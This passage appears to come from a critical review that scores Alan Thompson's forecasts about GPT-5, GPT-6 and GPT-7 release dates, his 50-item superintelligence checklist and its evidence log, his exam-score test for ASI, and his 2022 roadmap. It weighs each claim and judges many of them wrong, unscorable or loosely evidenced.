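Thompson later changed the label on his October 2024 chip-delivery entry from "GPT-6 (2025)" to "GPT-6 (2026)". The commentary on his GPT-5 page still gave the year as 2025 in a saved copy whose timeline runs to March 2026, but as 2026 in a copy from late June. He therefore changed the commentary more than a year after the entry's date, but before Astra came out.

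Thompson did correctly forecast a 2026 release, but he did not make that forecast in 2024. By April 2026, his timeline listed GPT-6 under 2026 and GPT-7 under 2027. The 2026 forecast deserves some credit, although Altman had already said publicly that the next big model was in training. OpenAI's choice of name also mattered. The Information reported on 1 August 2026 that the company hadn't decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or treat it as another GPT-5 model, such as GPT-5.7.

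Thompson's forecast for GPT-7 is still open. He expects OpenAI to start training the model, finish training it and release it within 2027. By his dates, GPT-5 took about seven months from the start of training to release, and GPT-6 took about eight. At that pace, OpenAI would have to start training GPT-7 by about May 2027 for him to be right.

| Forecast | Date made | Outcome | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
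| GPT-5 in training Dec 2023–Apr 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan–Apr 2025, by Thompson's later dates | Wrong |
| GPT-5's training ends 15 Mar 2024 | 8 Mar 2024 | OpenAI had only "recently begun" its next model in May 2024 | Wrong |
| GPT-5 released after the Nov 2024 elections | 8 Mar 2024 | 7 Aug 2025 | Right, but only an earliest date |
| GPT-5 has 52.5 trillion parameters | May 2024 | Not disclosed | Cannot be scored; not a serious estimate |
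| GPT-5 trained on more than 70 trillion tokens | Aug 2024 | Not disclosed | Cannot be scored |
| GPT-5 released in 2024 | By Oct 2024 | 7 Aug 2025 | Wrong |
| GPT-6 in training Dec 2024–Jun 2025 | By Oct 2024 | About Jan–Jul 2026, by Thompson's later dates | Wrong |
| GPT-6 released in 2025 | By Oct 2024 | 3 Sep 2026 | Wrong |
| GPT-6 trained on more than 100,000 chips | By Oct 2024 | More than 100,000 | Right, but only a minimum |
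| GPT-6 has trillions of parameters and quadrillions of training tokens | By Oct 2024 | Not disclosed | Cannot be scored |
| GPT-6 learns in real time | By Oct 2024 | Thompson was still waiting for adaptive learning | Wrong on the natural reading |
| GPT-6 released in 2026 | By Apr 2026 | 3 Sep 2026 | Right |
| GPT-7 released in 2027 | By Apr 2026 | Not yet known | Open |

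## The superintelligence checklist and the claim that superintelligence has begun

Thompson named years for OpenAI's models, so anyone could tell when he got them wrong. His forecasts about superintelligence mostly lack dates. In November 2024 Thompson (2024), in *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)*, listed 50 events he was looking forward to and sorted them into three phases:

- Items 1–21 are about science and medicine. They include the first major new mathematical proof, a new element on the periodic table and 100 million surgeries by AI with no human help.
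- Items 22–32 are about government and the economy. They include a trillion-dollar company run by AI, a basic income for everyone in some country, a country governed mainly by AI and the end of crime.
- Items 33–50 are about the physical world. They include a million humanoid robots at work, a ban on human driving, a terraformed planet and faster-than-light travel.

Thompson gives no dates for the items, saying only that the milestones "will take some time" and may come in a different order. No item can therefore count as a miss, even if faster-than-light travel, which known physics rules out, has not appeared in a thousand years. When one of the milestones happens, he deserves some credit for having named it, but none for the timing.

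Several items, such as "Housing optimized", would be hard to score even with dates. Others don't require superintelligence, since any parliament could vote for a basic income without it. Thompson also calls the items "lagging indicators", which suggests that he expects them after superintelligence arrives. If so, a mostly empty checklist is no evidence that superintelligence hasn't arrived.

Thompson made one forecast about the list that can be scored. On 7 April 2026, the header of his *Claude Mythos* (2026), a special edition of The Memo, gave the count as 0/50 and added "no expected movement until post-AGI". The forecast was wrong, because six weeks later he marked two items as achieved while his AGI countdown was still at 97%.

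### What the log counts as progress

Thompson keeps a log under the checklist, in which he tags each news item with the numbers of the indicators it supports. Going by those tags, on 14 November 2026 he had 2 items achieved, 36 partially achieved and 12 with no entry at all. (The 36 include item 24, a region with a basic income. Its only entry is about a report that Thompson himself wrote recommending something similar, and he labelled it "INFO only", so 35 may be fairer.)

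Thompson's label "partially achieved" means very little. He says it covers funded programmes and "enabling work", and doesn't mean that an item is close to completion. Eight items have the label solely because of the US president's executive order of November 2025, which launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI on the government's scientific data. Those eight include terraforming another planet, the end of rubbish and the end of traditional economics. In August 2026, after a viewer pointed out that his status grid didn't match his animation, Thompson added nine Genesis items to the grid at once. He published the correction, but nothing had happened that month to bring any of them closer.

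Some of the other evidence is just as loosely related to the items it is meant to support. For item 47, the first colony on another planet, Thompson cites two planet candidates that amateurs found using Anthropic's Claude. They are 116 and 218 light-years away, and the farther one has a temperature of about 227°C. For item 39, the ban on human driving, he cites GPT-6 Astra's drive around a cone course. It covered 134.7 metres in 5 minutes 22 seconds (about 1.5 km/h), with a human supervisor ready to brake.

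### Checking individual items

On 20 May 2026, Thompson ticked items 4 (a major new proof) and 5 (a major conjecture resolved) in *First ASI indicators achieved (#4 & #5 mathematics)* (2026). The same day, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that a suitably scaled square grid was essentially the best arrangement, so that the maximum number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ could be 0.014. Even with so small a δ, the number of pairs exceeds the grid's by any given factor once *n* is large enough.

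Both ticks hold up. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), from a research institute that warns about the dangers of AI, lists a companion paper on the disproof by nine mathematicians, including Sawin and the Fields medallist Tim Gowers. *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem*, a column from the Mathematical Association of America, says the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored. The model's contribution was to assume that Erdős was wrong and keep going until it had a counterexample. The column continues, "If a grad student had done that, they would now be a celebrity." In October Thompson logged a second result that would justify the ticks even if the first was not major enough. OpenAI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a roughly 30-year-old assumption behind hundreds of papers on how long hard problems take to solve.

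However, both ticks came from the same event. Resolving a major conjecture takes a major proof, so item 5 could hardly have happened without item 4.

Item 2, "Recursive code self-optimization achieved", has almost 30 entries. The early ones are weak, such as Google's statement in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code. The later ones are much stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the low-level code that the company uses to serve its models, which cut serving costs by 20%. Systems that edit their own code existed well before then, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (Kahn, 2025). Thompson hasn't ticked this item. One could argue that he should, but his caution seems right, since "recursive" suggests a loop in which each improved version makes the next improvement with little human help.

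He is also cautious about item 10, a million people receiving personalized education from AI with no human assistance. In May 2026 he logged a tutor from the company Brilliant that works without human involvement, and wrote that Brilliant had more than 10 million learners. The item is complete if at least a tenth of them use the tutor.

By contrast, item 8 is a new element on the periodic table. Apart from the Genesis order, its only support is a coolant that Microsoft's AI system found in May 2025. A coolant is a compound of known elements, so finding one is useful chemistry but not progress toward element 119.

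The list needed more items like item 33, a million fully autonomous humanoids in the workplace, because its number lets readers measure progress. China had registered just over 28,000 humanoids by May 2026, under 3% of a million, and registered robots aren't necessarily at work or fully autonomous. Tesla has designed its line in Fremont, California, to make about a million robots a year eventually, but Thompson puts its 2026 output in the hundreds to low thousands in his own entry. "Partially achieved" is reasonable here.

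### Withdrawn, repeated and missing discoveries

In November 2026 Thompson logged the discovery of a Maya site in Mexico. A team of 48 AI agents had searched NASA laser scans of the jungle overnight, and Mexico's archaeology institute replied that it had no record of the site. On 11 November he withdrew the entry because archaeologists had already mapped the site in a 2025 paper that the agents missed. He handled the mistake well by leaving the original text up with a warning and an explanation.

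Thompson was less careful with an entry from August 2025. The mathematician Michel van Garrel had said in a Google video that Gemini Deep Think seemed to have proved a conjecture "right away with a completely different method". Thompson logged this under item 5, conjectures resolved, but one of the links beside the entry is marked "previously resolved by van Garrel". A new proof of a known result can be valuable, but it doesn't resolve a conjecture. The entry is still in his table of discoveries from 2025, without the note.

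The 32 discoveries in the same table include a computer-checked proof of the Prime Number Theorem, which mathematicians first proved in the 1890s, and a statement that Gowers thought he could have proved in about an hour. The total is therefore too high, although many of the others, such as solutions to listed open problems, are real discoveries.

Thompson also applies the checklist's criteria loosely. Item 22 is an AI-run company with a *valuation* of US$1 billion. His evidence is Medvi, a telehealth start-up on track for $1.8 billion in annual *sales*, and a Stockholm café where an AI manager took in about $5,700 in two weeks. The New York Times later corrected its article on Medvi. Thompson noted the correction but added that "the facts remain". In his newsletter of 24 May 2026, he called entries like the café "early indicators", which is a better description than "partially achieved".

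After ticking items 4 and 5, Thompson stopped tracking mathematics on the page. In an August 2026 newsletter, he explained that he considered it "a solved problem", though the same newsletter reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The decision doesn't affect the count, since both maths items were already ticked, but it leaves much of the best evidence of superhuman ability out of the log. OpenAI published more than 700 proofs in the following months, and Thompson logged a few results only for their implications for physics, computing or cost.

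### Superintelligence by exam score

The checklist has no pass mark, and Thompson uses a separate rule to decide which models count as superintelligent. He considers a model likely to be "an ASI system" if it scores above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and above 90% on GPQA, two tests of expert academic knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was the first to qualify, with 53.1% on HLE and 91.3% on GPQA. Thompson calls it an early ASI model, "though without continual learning".

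The rule can't show that a model meets Thompson's definition of ASI, which is expert-level performance in practically any field. GPQA covers only biology, physics and chemistry. HLE is broader, but both tests consist of questions with short, known answers. A model could pass both and still be unable to run a clinical trial, win a court case or manage a building site. The rule also has no date on the page, so it isn't clear whether Thompson chose the thresholds before or after he saw scores close to them.

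Thompson's numbers are also inconsistent. He gives HLE a "ceiling" of 51.3% and GPQA one of 80%, presumably meaning the best score a perfect candidate could get, given that some questions are faulty. But his GPQA threshold is ten points above that ceiling. Even by guessing among the four options on the faulty fifth of the test, a perfect candidate would average only 85%. Since models score above 90%, either his ceiling is too low or they are matching mistakes in the answer key, in which case the last few points aren't a sign of intelligence. His HLE ceiling has the same problem, as Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 74.2% with tools.

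In the letter that accompanies the checklist, Thompson wrote that superintelligence would come after AGI. Yet his countdown to AGI was at 97% when Opus 4.6 qualified, so by his own figures AI had surpassed experts before it matched the average person.

The best reply is that Thompson requires a body for AGI but not for ASI, so a model can be brilliant at physics and still not count as AGI because no robot can assemble a bookcase. This distinction is coherent and describes the models of 2026 rather well. In *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, he notes that he now updates the superhuman checklist more often than the countdown to an average human.

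But the reply addresses only the lack of a body, and many fields, such as surgery, need hands, so "practically any field" has to mean practically any desk job. Thompson also treats continual learning as a requirement for AGI, yet Opus 4.6's lack of it was only a caveat. It is hard to see why a machine would need to keep learning to match an average person but not an expert.

Thompson's labels changed over the following months. In April he wrote that superintelligence was "imminent" and called Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6, "proto-ASI". His page on the model, Thompson (2026), quotes a commentary that credits him with calling it "early" superintelligence, and the checklist log now also uses that label. In May he described OpenAI's Erdős result as the first publicly visible ASI achievement, but added that "truly transformative" systems were still ahead.

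Thompson argued in May that a system has "entered ASI territory" if it solves problems the best human experts couldn't. That would be a sensible test if the system did so across many fields. In two older log entries, about chip circuits and a new material, he insisted that superintelligence "must be general". The OpenAI model was general, unlike the systems in those entries, but the theorem he was celebrating was an achievement in only one field.

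### Whether the singularity had begun in 2025

Thompson had made a bigger claim a year earlier, writing in The Memo on 28 May 2025 that it was likely "we are already living through the early stages of the singularity", because language models were already making discoveries in labs around the world. In his report from the end of 2024, he had stated the same claim as fact.

Two days after the newsletter, Sexton (2025) wrote in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?* that the singularity comes when AI is more intelligent than people and better than they are at improving AI. AI in May 2025 met neither condition. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that a model would need to score about 85% on its test of past research tasks to fully replace the company's researchers, but the unreleased model in the report scored only 62.8%.

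Thompson could answer that he wrote "early stages" and was talking about discoveries. On that weaker reading, he was early but right about the direction. By May 2025 his log listed only a handful of discoveries, including the coolant and a paper by an AI system that passed peer review. By late 2026 it included new physics calculations and working drug candidates. Sam Altman also claimed, in June 2025, that the world was past the "event horizon", and Kahn thought he might be right.

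The rest of Thompson's statement is impossible to check. He added that AI was behind new inventions "even if the role of AI is deliberately obscured" and humans took all the credit. If hidden discoveries count, his claim would have been equally consistent with no known AI discoveries at all.

### The 2022 roadmap

Thompson's earliest broad forecast has something like a deadline. In *Roadmap*, Thompson (2022) wrote that he had deliberately avoided specific predictions about AI, but suggested that readers treat the report as "a 48-month view from 2022 to 2026". He published it in July 2022, so the period ended in July 2026.

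| Forecast in July 2022 | Position by 2026 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connecting a brain interface becomes an option, as with a mobile phone | Neuralink's main study had 21 participants in September; China had approved an implant for people with paralysis | Wrong |
| Classroom education is over | Schools remained open, and El Salvador was bringing AI tutoring into its own | Wrong |
| Basic income is "next" | A South Korean official had proposed a national dividend; Thompson had logged no country with a basic income | Wrong |
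| AI largely replaces human labour, "perhaps soon" | Most work still needed people | Cannot be scored |
| Mental wellness is the new normal, and AI helps to reset it instantly | Thompson hadn't marked even one mental health condition as resolved | Wrong |

Thompson's brain interface forecast was the furthest off. He wrote that "a few months" later, people would have instant mental access to whatever they needed, including films they could create by thinking. The interfaces of 2026 are impressive for other reasons. One let a man with ALS who had lost his speech tell his wife he loved her by imagining the words.

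A reader in 2022 would have expected to see most of this by now. Thompson's phrase "perhaps consider this report as a 48-month view" may be too loose to be a deadline, but he also wrote that this was not a decades-long view and that it was "happening right now". He included a chart from a UN economist showing that major discoveries take decades to work their way through policy, but argued that good news travels faster, citing Covid vaccines as one example. Basic income, at least, has moved closer to the chart's pace than to the one he predicted.

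The November 2024 checklist repeats all five themes without a time frame. Brain interfaces, AI education, basic income, optional jobs and mental health appear as items 10–13, 24–26 and 41–44. Thompson published the checklist 28 months into his 48-month view.

### Advice for life after AGI

In *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI*, Thompson (2024) lists six things he does himself and says they aren't advice for anyone else. He tries to stay alive and healthy, spend time with friends and family, and enjoy his hobbies, which include archery and fragrances. The other three are living near the centres of technology, not buying property, and keeping informed, for which he suggests subscribing to The Memo.

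Most of this is sensible whether or not AGI arrives, and almost none of it has a date. He did say that AI would keep improving through 2025, and it did. The page also mentions 2027, but that year comes from Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that the next three years might be the last she worked.

Two of the six points depend on forecasts. Thompson expected cities such as Shanghai and Los Angeles to be among the first to get humanoid robots. Shanghai at least looks like a good choice, since six humanoids ran a convenience store there for 24 hours in November 2026. His advice against buying a house is riskier because it relies on an undated forecast. He wrote that slaving away for a house would look absurd "very soon", although he had first decided against buying one more than a decade earlier, for unrelated reasons. Item 40 on his checklist is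 the point at which people no longer want to buy houses, and it is one of the 12 items for which he hasn't logged any evidence.

By October 2026 Thompson had sent a 67-page report to South Australia's royal commission on AI. *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026), from the state's Department of the Premier and Cabinet, describes the commission as a broad, evidence-based inquiry into the opportunities and implications of AI. Thompson recommended that the state become the first "ASI-ready jurisdiction", ask AI to redesign the work of government and, "in deliberately provocative terms", aim for 100% unemployment, with housing, healthcare and other essentials no longer tied to a job. The commission must report to the state's governor by 1 July 2027.
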